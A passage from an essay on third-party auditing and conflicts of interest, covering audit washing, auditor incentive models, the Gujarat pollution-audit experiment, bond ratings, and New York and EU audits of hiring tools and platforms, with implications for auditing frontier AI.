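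The history of welfare work supports this objection. H. H. Vreeland's employees had good reason to keep things from a doctor who both helped them and reported on them. Users who asked an auditor to settle a private complaint might be just as guarded if they expected their words to appear in a report.

Auditors do not mediate, but they can still help the people affected by establishing facts for another body to use when it handles complaints and bargains over a remedy. The Russell Sage Foundation's investigators in Colorado took no part in pay negotiations, but anyone who did could read their findings on the company's plan.

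An auditor can also listen to both sides while keeping a distance from them. Under the proposal by Brundage and his co-authors, the company can correct factual errors in a draft, supply missing evidence and respond to the preliminary conclusions. The auditor keeps a record of these responses, and either side can take a serious disagreement to arbitration. These are sensible protections for the company against an unfair report. But an auditor who hears only from the developer is already closer to one side. Taking evidence from users too, and recording how the report dealt with it, would not make the auditor any more of a mediator.

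### Audit washing

A more damaging objection is that an audit can make a company look trustworthy without changing what it does, which critics call audit washing. The company advertises that it passed, and journalists, customers and officials who might have pressed it for changes assume that somebody has dealt with the problem. Users may then be worse off than if there had been no audit, because they have lost the outside pressure and gained nothing in return.

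The worry that people will carry out audits for the comfort of having done so is older than AI auditing. Power, in *The Audit Society*, describes an explosion of auditing in Britain and North America from the early 1980s, which spread from company accounts to medicine, teaching and the environment. He asks what it means for a society to invest so heavily in checking, and his subtitle, *Rituals of Verification*, hints at this worry.

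ICLR Blogposts' *Fairness Audits as Theater* makes a similar criticism of audits that look for bias in AI systems. It argues that these audits work as "legitimation theater" and can create a false sense that the problem has been resolved, while further marginalizing the communities most affected. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) argue in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* that current approaches to auditing AI can be actively harmful.

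Company-town professionals could lend an employer the same kind of respectability. Some of the employers who answered Magnusson said that housing was good publicity for the company, although this was the least common of the fourteen benefits the employers named. A handsome village by a famous planner could impress visitors who never asked about wages. So neither payment nor the risk of false reassurance distinguishes auditors from planners.

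One reply is that the criticism applies mainly to bad audits. Manheim and colleagues themselves think external audits are better than internal ones, which easily turn into "safety-washing", but they say external audits need credible standards, which the industry cannot credibly write. Auditors can also make their reports harder to misuse. Brundage and his co-authors want every report to state which risks the auditor left out and why, including any that the company refused to open to inspection. If a company then boasted about passing, a journalist could check what the audit had covered.

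This reply addresses misleading audits but not accurate ones that nobody acts on. The auditor in the company town could describe the rents perfectly and the company could go on collecting them. To solve this, somebody other than the auditor has to be able to demand a response. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have required developers to answer the verifier's recommendations, while the Illinois audit rules leave it to readers of the published report to demand a response.

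## How payment by the audited firm affects what auditors report

Requiring a company to respond to an audit does little good if the audit is false. The company usually chooses and pays its auditor, who may lose a customer by reporting a fault. Economists have modelled when this should tempt an auditor to keep quiet, and some have measured what happens when someone else chooses and pays the auditor. The best evidence comes from audits of polluting factories and ratings of corporate bonds.

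### What honesty costs an auditor

In *Auditor size and audit quality*, DeAngelo (1981) defined audit quality as the probability, in the market's judgement, that the auditor will both discover a fault in the client's accounts and report it. In *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, Simunic and Stein (1986) summarise her reasoning about why an auditor might not report a fault it discovers. The first audit of a company costs the most because the auditors have to learn how the company works. Audit firms competing for a new client bid less than the first year will cost and plan to recover the loss from later, cheaper audits. The client can take away that future profit by leaving early, which gives it power over the auditor.

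An auditor can also lose money by keeping quiet about a fault, because its other clients may leave if the fault becomes known. DeAngelo treated the profit from those clients as a kind of bond that the auditor would forfeit by cheating.

Suppose an audit firm finds that a client, from which it expects $4 million in future profit, has hidden a large debt. If the firm reports the debt, there is a 50 percent chance that the client will replace the firm, so reporting costs it $2 million on average. If the firm keeps quiet, there is a 10 percent chance that the debt will be discovered and cost it $15 million in damages and lost business. That is $1.5 million on average, or $500,000 less than reporting. The table shows how this comparison changes with the circumstances.

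| Circumstances | Average cost of reporting | Average cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The client can dismiss the auditor | $2 million | $1.5 million | Silence |
| The chance of exposure doubles to 20 percent | $2 million | $3 million | Reporting |
| The client cannot dismiss the auditor | Nothing | $1.5 million | Reporting |
| The client cannot dismiss the auditor, and nobody would ever find out | Nothing | Nothing | Neither |

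When the client cannot dismiss the auditor, reporting becomes cheaper for the auditor than not reporting, even if the client still pays the fee. The client could offer a bribe, but it would have to exceed $1.5 million, whereas threatening to change auditors costs nothing. In the last row, the auditor has no financial reason to lie or to work hard.

A rule like the one in Illinois, which bars fees that depend on the result, would not change the first row, because the $4 million comes from future audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* makes the same point about AI.

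The size of the bond depends on how many other clients the auditor has. If exposure would drive them all away, and each is worth $4 million, an auditor with two other clients risks losing $8 million and one with ten risks $40 million. At a 10 percent chance of exposure, staying silent would cost the small auditor $800,000 on average and the large one $4 million. Only the large auditor does better by reporting. DeAngelo concluded that bigger audit firms should be more independent.

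This assumes that the other clients want an honest auditor. A planner like John Nolen had many clients for his company towns, but they were all employers. A welfare secretary usually worked for only one employer.

Simunic and Stein objected that nobody had shown that audits become much cheaper after the first year, and they thought DeAngelo had said too little about why a client might want a trustworthy auditor. Auditors may also be less calculating than DeAngelo assumed. *Contingent economic rents* reports an experiment with 73 audit partners from four of the five largest American accounting firms. The researchers varied whether the auditor had bid low for the work and whether the client also bought other services. They found that the prospect of future income could strengthen a partner's wish to keep the client, and that this wish then distorted how the partner read the evidence. The risk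 of exposure will not deter an auditor who sincerely believes her flattering report.

### Changing the auditors' incentives in Gujarat

In 1996 the high court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered factories with high pollution potential to have a yearly environmental audit. For the plants in the later experiment, a private audit firm visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and sends its report to the plant and the state's pollution control board. The plant chooses and pays the firm.

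The court included several safeguards. Audit teams must have scientific qualifications and renew their certification every two years, no firm may audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board can strike off auditors who file false reports. Even so, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and plants all said the system produced unreliable information. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, when a proper one at a typical textile factory would have cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

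With the pollution board's cooperation, the researchers took all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They left 240 under the old system and moved 233, chosen at random, to a new one for the audits of 2009 and 2010. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit. It came from a central pool of money that the researchers had raised for the study.
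3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that this could happen.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

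Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7 percent of these plants exceeded the limit for suspended particles, which harm the lungs and heart. The colleges found that 59 percent did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious, compared with 19 percent of the colleges' readings. Across all the pollutants, 29 percent of the audit readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit.

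The new system reduced these false passes by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more pollution at the plants assigned to it than at the plants that had hired it. The improvement therefore did not come from recruiting more honest firms. It was also incomplete, since 39 percent of the auditors' particle readings under the new system were still just below the limit, compared with 14 percent of the colleges' readings.

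Plants under the new system also polluted less. When the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants about six months after the last audits, the average was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower under the new system. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants under the old system enlarged the estimate, which fell to 0.11 when the researchers capped the most extreme 1 percent of readings.

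The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions and many remained over the limit. These plants probably cut the most because an accurate report put them at the greatest risk of severe penalties. The board threatened to close a plant or cut off its utilities in over 70 percent of cases where its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent of cases where pollution was less than 50 percent over the limit.

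Duflo and colleagues introduced the new system as a package, so their experiment cannot isolate the effect of payment or of any other part. Plants no longer chose or paid their auditors, and the auditors faced outside checks and earned nearly twice the usual fee. The plants also did not pay into the central pool, so the experiment did not test a pool funded by the audited firms.

The evidence about the separate parts is weaker. Auditors under the new system already reported more pollution in the first year, before the accuracy bonus existed. Their readings then jumped when the bonus began at the start of the second year, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. But the researchers did not assign the bonus at random, so something else might have changed at the same time.

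They also argue that each part depended on the others. If a central pool had paid the auditors but plants had still chosen them, plants could have shopped for a lenient one. If the researchers had assigned auditors without checking their work, a plant could have paid its auditor on the side. Checks alone would have left auditors with a reason to become known for leniency, since plants would still have decided whom to hire.

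The old system shows that sending audit reports to somebody with the power to act is not enough if the reports are unreliable. Auditors already sent their reports to a regulator that could close a factory. But plants chose their own auditors, which made the reports so unreliable that the regulator's reviews were mostly a formality.

### When bond issuers started to pay

A credit rating is an agency's judgement of how likely a borrower is to repay. Until July 1974, investors paid Standard and Poor's for its corporate bond ratings. The agency then began charging the companies that issued the bonds, as its rival Moody's had done since 1970. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after the change.

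When investors paid Standard and Poor's, it gave lower ratings than Moody's. Once issuers paid both agencies, Standard and Poor's raised its ratings and the difference disappeared. A general improvement in the bonds does not explain the rise, because Moody's ratings served as a benchmark. Standard and Poor's raised its ratings only for bonds where it had more reason to please the issuer, either because it expected a higher fee or because the bond was of lower quality and the issuer had more to gain.

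Jiang and colleagues put the average increase at about a fifth of a rating category, as if one bond in five had moved up a full category. They estimate that this lowered the interest rate by about a tenth of a percentage point and saved the typical issuer $51,000 a year in 1974. The distortion was much smaller than in Gujarat, where some auditors seem to have invented their readings.

The study comes closer than the Gujarat experiment to isolating the effect of payment, because the agency did not also introduce assigned raters or outside checks when it began charging issuers. But paying for the ratings also gave issuers bargaining power, since they could threaten to take their business elsewhere. The comparison also doesn't establish which ratings were more accurate. Standard and Poor's could have been too harsh before 1974, although that would not easily explain why it became more generous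 only where it had more to gain.

More recent events support this. *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) reports that both agencies settled with the US government for contributing to the financial crisis by inflating their ratings of mortgage-backed securities. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Griffin and Tang that compared two teams at one agency. The surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the more business-minded team that rated them, and the gap between their judgements predicted later downgrades, so some of the agency's staff could apparently see the problem.

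### What changed after Enron

Enron, a Texas energy company, collapsed in 2001 after years of false accounting. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, collapsed soon afterwards. In 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created a nonprofit board that can decide who may audit public companies, investigate auditors and fine them. The Act also sharply restricted the other services that auditors could sell to the companies they audit, and moved the hiring of the auditor from a company's managers to a committee of its directors.

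The audited company still pays its auditor and can still replace it. Three former chairmen of the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission had recommended requiring companies to change auditors periodically, but Congress did not adopt this. It also left the credit-rating agencies as they were and only asked for a report on them. Eleven years later, Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

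A reform can change an auditor's incentives even if the audited firm still pays for the audit. In the invented example, suppose that $3 million of the expected $4 million came from consulting. If consulting were banned, only $1 million would be at stake, so a 50 percent chance of losing the client would cost the auditor $500,000, less than the $1.5 million cost of staying silent. A board that inspects audits also makes it more likely that an auditor's silence will be exposed. Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest* judged that the limits on selling other services seemed to be working for auditors. Rating agencies could still sell such services, and in 2015 Moody's earned $1.2 billion from them, on top of $2.3 billion from ratings.

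### When reputation is enough

Some evidence suggests that auditors can resist even their most valuable clients. *Does Size Matter?* (Reynolds and Francis, 2000) examined audits by the largest accounting firms for the 1996 financial year. No client was important to a whole firm, since even the largest made up less than 0.2 percent of the business the firm audited. But the average client made up about 8 percent in a local office, where people could lose their jobs if a big client left. If fees made auditors lenient, the effect should have appeared in these offices.

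One study examined 2,439 companies that had lost money or run short of cash. An auditor who doubts that such a company will survive another year has to say so in the audit report, which can frighten lenders and lead the company to change auditors. Auditors gave this warning to 224 of the companies. Clients that were more important to the audit office were more likely to receive it. They also had less freedom to make their earnings look better through accounting adjustments.

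Reynolds and Francis thought the auditors were protecting themselves, because a failed audit of a large company attracts more publicity and bigger lawsuits. They calculated that if General Motors lost a tenth of its market value and its shareholders sued for the loss, the claim would exceed the annual worldwide revenue of any of these accounting firms.

Their study assumes that auditors reported objectively on their smaller clients, which is an important limitation. If an office was too lenient with everyone but slightly less so with its largest clients, the results would look the same. About a year before Enron failed, when the Securities and Exchange Commission was considering a ban on consulting for audit clients, Francis sent it the paper as evidence that fees from large clients were not making auditors lenient. He held a professorship named after KPMG, one of the firms in the study.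 Readers would want to know this for the same reason they want to know who paid for an audit, though it does not make the findings wrong.

Clients can have their own reasons to want a strict auditor. Simunic and Stein point out that a bank may charge more for a loan, or refuse it, if it does not trust the borrower's accounts. An honest company can therefore save money by hiring an auditor known for catching errors. The company has this incentive because it wants money from the same people whom false accounts would hurt.

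A textile factory in Gujarat gained nothing by impressing its neighbours with a strict auditor, because they did not lend it money and most were probably not its customers. A reputation for leniency was therefore often worth more to an auditor there than one for accuracy, although Duflo and colleagues mention some evidence that more accurate auditors could charge higher prices. A job applicant rejected by screening software is in the same position as the factory's neighbours. The employer who buys the software may want a cheap audit that satisfies the law, and the applicant is not buying anything, so cannot bargain over the price.

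Professional sanctions and lawsuits work only if somebody can discover a false report. Gujarat's board could always strike off a dishonest auditor, but false reports were common until the colleges began to repeat the measurements. Arthur Andersen's end shows that the punishment can be as severe as DeAngelo supposed, and that even the risk of such a punishment did not ensure that a large firm would audit its client properly.

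### How far the evidence applies to AI

Nobody appears to have compared what AI evaluators report when different people pay or appoint them. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (November 2026) calls for research on how conflicts of interest affect AI evaluators' judgement. METR's public criticism of Anthropic is a single case, so it does not show how often other evaluators soften their findings.

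The nearest recent work, *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), deals with control over resources in twelve African projects for evaluating AI. Evaluators who designed their own tests but relied on others for computing power, funding or access to models were at most partly independent. This result follows partly from the definition, because the researchers counted an evaluator as independent only if it could continue its work without the provider's approval. They did not test whether the dependent evaluators' findings were less accurate.

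DeAngelo's reasoning probably applies to AI auditors, and in some ways the pressure on them may be stronger. There are only a few frontier developers, so losing one as a client is serious. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that a common warning sign in other fields is a client that provides more than 10 or 15 percent of an auditor's fees, and AI auditors may find it hard to stay below that. The organisations are also small. METR has between 21 and 50 staff and Apollo Research about 15 to 20, so they have few other clients whose trust they could lose. However, a donor who supports a nonprofit evaluator because it is independent might stop giving if the evaluator hid a danger, so donors could help discourage misreporting, as other clients do in DeAngelo's model.

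AI auditors also have a lot to learn about each developer's systems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that this learning has to start over when evaluators rotate. Duflo and colleagues expected the same difficulty in financial auditing and suggested that assignments there might need to last longer than a year. The plants in their study needed only about three days of visits a year, so changing auditors took little extra work.

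The 80 percent fall in false reports can't be used as a forecast for AI. The colleges in Gujarat could repeat a measurement with the same equipment at the same chimney and compare the two numbers. An AI auditor often has to judge whether an argument is convincing, and honest experts may disagree about that. The developer may also have changed the model by the time somebody repeats the test. Developers may not respond as the factories did, because the dirtiest factories faced a regulator that regularly cut off electricity.

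Bias in AI auditing may also be harder to detect than an invented number. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) points out that technology companies control the data researchers need and provide much of their funding. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found that half of the social media research in top journals came from authors with industry ties, such as past funding or employment, and that most of these ties were undisclosed. Authors with such ties paid less attention to the effects of platform-wide features.

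Companies may prefer to fund researchers who already study other things, so that pattern does not prove that the money changed anyone's research interests. But if AI developers influence their auditors in a similar way, every number in a report could be correct even though the most awkward subject was missing. Repeating the auditor's tests, as the colleges did in Gujarat, would not reveal the omission, so someone would also have to check which questions the auditor chose not to ask.

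## What audits have done for job applicants and platform users

New York City law specifies what auditors of hiring software must examine. Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from screening applicants with certain automated tools unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The city was the first jurisdiction to require such audits of commercial software. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires each of the largest online platforms to be audited every year. Under both laws, a company hires an auditor to examine something that affects people outside the company.

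### What the New York audit calculates

The auditor of a hiring tool mainly counts how often the tool moves people from different groups on to the next stage. Suppose an insurer uses a tool to screen 2,000 applications:

| Group | Applied | Moved on | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,000 | 300 | 30 percent | 1.00 |
| Women | 1,000 | 200 | 20 percent | 0.67 |

The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most successful group, so the women's ratio is 20 divided by 30, or about 0.67. Under a rule of thumb called the "four-fifths rule", the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces civil rights law at work, generally treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of a discriminatory effect. The women's ratio could be low because the tool marks women down for career breaks or because a larger share of the men had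 the experience the job needs, and the ratio alone doesn't show which. A ratio above 0.8 doesn't rule out discrimination either.

The auditor must repeat the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations such as Black women, but may leave out any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. The law does not require a calculation for age or disability, so a New York bias audit would not check whether a system automatically rejects older applicants. In 2023 the federal agency settled a case over a system that had done so, according to *Null Compliance*, a study of the New York law by Wright and colleagues (2024).

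When a tool gives applicants a score instead of a decision, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. If equal numbers of men and women apply, and 51 percent of the men and 49 percent of the women score above the median, the impact ratio is 0.96. But if the employer interviews only the top tenth of applicants, and that group includes 12 percent of the men and 8 percent of the women, the ratio for interviews is 0.67. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, point out that employers set different cut-off scores, so the published ratio may not reflect how any one of them uses the tool.

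Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the law also does not specify how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it.

### Who can be the auditor

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) sets out the rules on auditor independence that the agency enforces. Auditors are not independent if they work for the employer or for the vendor that supplies the tool, or if they have helped to develop, distribute or use it. They also may not have a direct or material indirect financial interest in either company. The city does not approve auditors or keep a list of them, and applicants have no say in who is chosen. The employer either hires an auditor or, if it contributed its own data or is using the tool for the first time, relies on an audit that the vendor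 arranged.

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners in the second half of 2023 and found that they disagreed about what independence required. Some sold clients both audits and advice on fixing bias, while others thought auditors should never give advice. Many had audited companies they already had a relationship with. Some employers had let another of their own departments do the audit, which the city's definition rules out. One interviewee, who helped companies prepare for audits, cared about job candidates but did not think the firm had to satisfy their needs, which were "so different from the needs of an enterprise".

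Auditors who wanted to do the job well often struggled to get data. The law puts duties only on the employer, but the vendor usually holds the records. One auditor described having to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor to get them. Some clients shared their data freely only after the first results revealed a problem. Another client had no record of its applicants' sex and assumed that half were women because about half the national population is. The auditor who had pressed the vendor said the sampling rules were so loose that a dishonest auditor could easily pick records that gave excellent results.

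Applicants had little influence on the rules either. Groves and colleagues read the 46 public comments that the city received on its final draft in January 2023. Thirteen came from civil society groups, most of which focused on algorithmic accountability. Labor unions were barely represented, and only a few commenters explained what the details would mean for job seekers.

The law applies only to a tool that "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. Civil society groups wanted to drop this condition because employers could use it to exempt themselves. Industry wanted to keep it, and the city did. Under the final rules, an employer needs an audit if it gives a tool's score more weight than any other factor, but not if it gives the score and an interview equal weight. Each employer decides for itself which case applies, and applicants have no formal way to challenge the decision.

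### What applicants could find

An employer covered by the law must post a summary of the audit on its website. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also tell applicants who live in the city that it will use the tool and which qualifications or characteristics the tool assesses. A general notice on the careers page is enough.

New York City's AI hiring law requires employers to explain how applicants can request a reasonable accommodation under other laws, for example because of a disability, but it doesn't give them a right to opt out of the tool. Applicants who don't qualify for an accommodation may have to give up on the job to avoid the tool. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) overstates the law when it describes a right to opt out.

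In the autumn of 2023, Wright and colleagues asked 155 students to look for these documents as a job seeker would, spending up to half an hour on each employer. The students checked 391 employers, 267 of which were advertising jobs in New York at the time. The researchers confirmed that 18 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice.

The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have decided that the law did not cover theirs. Of the 26 that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers called the situation "null compliance", because nobody outside the company could tell whether a missing audit was a violation. Their sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so it is weak evidence about lower-paid work.

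Even published audits were of little use to applicants. Employers put them in website footers, FAQs and downloadable files, often among privacy notices and diversity statements. None of the audits explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply. They also gave no figures for human recruiters, so an applicant who distrusted the tool could not tell whether a person would have been fairer.

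Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in these reports were below 0.8, but the reports were probably not typical. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. Several knew of clients that had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers with the worst results have the strongest reason to do this, because hiding a bad result risks a fine of $500 to $1,500 a day, while publishing it may give evidence to someone suing for discrimination.

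### What the published audits left out

By November 2024 more audits had appeared, and Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours finding and analysing 116 of them. In 53 percent, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. A single low ratio is enough to put an audit in that group, and the reports in the earlier study contained about 30 ratios each, so the two findings conflict less than they seem to. Three firms, Holistic AI, DCI Consulting Group and BABL AI, had produced more than half of the reports.

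In 83 percent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. The auditor has to report the number of these applicants but leaves them out of the ratios. Suppose the insurer's tool advances 300 of 1,000 men and 270 of 1,000 women, so that the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.9, and another 400 applicants did not state their sex. If all 400 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 270 out of 1,400, or about 19 percent, and the ratio would fall to 0.64. If the tool advanced all 400 instead, the ratio would rise to 1.6.

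Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation wherever an audit disclosed the number of unknowns, and found that 70 percent of the ratios could really have been below 0.8. They acknowledged that the missing applicants were unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as everyone else, the share fell to 28 percent.

The law allows an auditor to use test data when an employer has too few records, and 16 percent of the reports did so. In some of these, the auditor had a computer generate applicants' scores at random, which reveals nothing about how the tool treats people. Other reports used data from real applicants, but those people may have applied to other employers. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted reports on tools from the vendor HireVue that seemed to share some of the same underlying results. The law allows employers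 to pool their data, but a JetBlue applicant could not tell how much of the report described JetBlue.

One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which that firm had failed a tool. The law never required companies to prove that their software "isn't sexist or racist", although early news reports said it did. The audits therefore risked becoming "audit washing", which reassures people without improving anything.

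Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) had warned of such confusion before the city began enforcement. In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, they catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations that audited algorithms or did closely related work. They found that audits were still poorly defined, and argued that without clear standards, claims that a product had been audited were hard to verify and might worsen bias and harm.

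### Complaints that did not arrive

Suppose an applicant rejected by the insurer finds its audit and sees the ratio of 0.67 for women. The insurer has published the result, as Local Law 144 requires, so it may keep using the tool. The applicant cannot sue under this law. If she suspects discrimination, she can go to the city's Commission on Human Rights, which enforces a different law.

If the insurer had posted no audit, she could complain to the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection through the city's 311 line. The department asks for the name and type of the tool, which she may have no way of knowing. Her call might also be misdirected. The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits government agencies, reviewed the department's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. According to DLA Piper, the reviewers made test calls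 to 311 about hiring tools, and 75 percent never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that an operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer it was about.

The department examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations in the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and how companies posted the results. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective".

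The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. But a low number of complaints is weak evidence of compliance when most test calls go to the wrong place. Wright and colleagues had thought the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller found that it had this power and rarely used it.

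The department fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations and part of another. It agreed to train staff, track complaints, check whether companies renewed their audits each year and consult the city's technology office. It declined to study why so few people complained, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate all 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, one of the busiest auditors under the law, and stricter enforcement would probably bring the firm more business, but their account of the figures agrees with DLA Piper's.

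Enforcement may become stronger. A new commissioner, Sam Levine, took over the department in 2026 with a larger budget, more staff and a new research division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them. In a speech that autumn, Levine emphasised enforcing the laws the city already has, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how these tools affect employees.

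Federal policy has moved the other way. The impact ratio measures disparate impact, in which a practice shuts out one group more than another, whether or not anyone intended it. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the Trump administration is attacking this part of civil rights law. Burrows considers the law one of the few existing ways to hold employers to account for automated decisions. If federal officials stop acting on disparate impact, a bad ratio becomes less useful to applicants, who would have to rely more on state and city law or on private lawsuits.

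### Yearly audits of the largest platforms

The European audits cover all the obligations that the Digital Services Act places on very large platforms and search engines, not just a set of ratios. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) explains that, under Article 37, an outside organisation must check compliance every year to "a reasonable level of assurance". One of these obligations is to offer users a version of the recommender system (the software that chooses what they see) that does not rely on profiling them.

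The auditor must also give one of three opinions, which *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) quotes from the Act: "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". An auditor who gives either of the last two must recommend specific measures and a timeframe for carrying them out. A New York auditor, by contrast, could report an impact ratio of 0.3 without recommending anything.

Suppose a platform offers a feed without profiling but hides the switch five menus deep. An auditor who thought this broke the rules could recommend moving the switch to the main menu within three months. If the platform agreed, millions of users would benefit, even if they had never heard of the audit. But a user whose account the platform had closed by mistake would still need another way to get it back.

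The platforms' users do not choose the auditors. In the first round, published in 2024, EY audited Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok, according to *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026). *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) lists EY's audits of Google Search and Pinterest among its sources. EY and KPMG are huge accounting firms, while a few specialists did most of the New York work. By DeAngelo's reasoning, a large firm has more clients to lose if somebody exposes a lenient audit, but Arthur Andersen was also large and still approved Enron's misleading accounts.

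Under the Act, each audit report must list the third parties that the auditor consulted, so readers can check whether a users' group or a children's charity was among them. This requirement does not by itself make the auditor consult anyone. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) argues for including civil society in Europe's system of AI audits. It also describes the European Commission's first draft of detailed rules for the platform audits. Under that draft, auditors would consider the risk of a violation, the risk that the platform's own controls would miss it, and the risk that the auditor would miss it too. Users could help reduce the last risk by reporting problems that the auditor had not thought to test for.

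Anyone can read the public versions of the reports, but these omit the confidential parts, and Pinterest's version has redactions. Article 40 of the Act gives outside researchers a separate way to obtain data from the platforms, which could allow them to study a subject the auditor skipped.

### The case for publishing audits anyway

Defenders of these laws can accept most of the criticism and still argue that a flawed public audit is better than none. Few applicants or users will read one, but regulators, journalists and lawyers have the time and skill to use it. An interviewee told Groves and colleagues that the New York law was like the first pancake, which is always pretty awful but has to come before the better ones.

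The Comptroller's review is good evidence for this argument. The 32 companies came from lists of published audits that researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled. Because the audits were public, state officials could repeat the city's checks and show how much it had missed. Gerchick and colleagues used the same kind of material to calculate what the missing data might conceal, and released their dataset.

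Publication worked best, though, against companies that had published something. An employer that had quietly decided the law did not apply to it would not have been on those lists. A public register would make audits easier to find, but it would not reveal an employer that had never commissioned one. Wright and colleagues propose closing this gap by applying the law to any tool that uses applicants' data to score or rank them, however much weight the employer says it gives the result.

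They also thought the law might do the most good inside companies, by making employers measure their tools' results and ask whether they needed the tools. One employer told them it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. An auditor told Groves and colleagues that clients tended to go through denial and despair before accepting that their systems might be biased. These accounts are encouraging, but they come from a few people who were willing to talk, and nobody knows whether discrimination in hiring has fallen. The employer that gave up its tools may have gone back to human recruiters, whose decisions the law does not require anyone to audit.

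Some interviewees expected audits to help applicants mainly through the courts, by giving them or a regulator grounds to act against an employer or vendor. A published ratio of 0.67 would give the insurer's rejected applicant a reason to consult a lawyer, and she could not have calculated it herself. The ratio would not prove that the tool had treated her unfairly, and one interviewee thought the burden of proof on an injured job seeker was impossibly high. Her lawyer would probably need the insurer's full records, including those of the people the auditor left out.

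## Ways of paying and appointing that give the affected side some control

Under both the New York and the European law, the company that needs an audit chooses the auditor, and applicants and users have no say in the choice. But a company can pay for an audit without controlling the auditor. Since 1900, employers and clothing brands have paid for landlords, inspectors and experts whom they could not dismiss at will, and workers sometimes helped choose them.

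### A village held in trust

George Cadbury, whose family firm made chocolate, built the village of Bournville beside its factory near Birmingham, England. According to a factsheet from Cadbury World, the brand's visitor attraction, he wanted to provide affordable houses for wage earners and to keep developers from surrounding the factory with dreary streets. In December 1900 he gave the land and houses to a new charity, the Bournville Village Trust. The trust had to spend its income on enlarging the estate and promoting housing reform, so the rents could not go to him or the firm.

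According to the Charity Commission's *Governing document Bournville Village Trust*, the charity exists to improve the condition of working people in and around Birmingham and elsewhere in Britain, not Cadbury's workers in particular. According to *A Study in Housing Reform*, a magazine article about the estate, the deed also limited factories to a fifteenth of the land, allowed the trustees to build schools, baths and hospitals, and required them to keep religious and political interests out of the trust's affairs. Cadbury at first sold 999-year leases, but buyers often resold them at a high profit, so the estate went back to ordinary letting.

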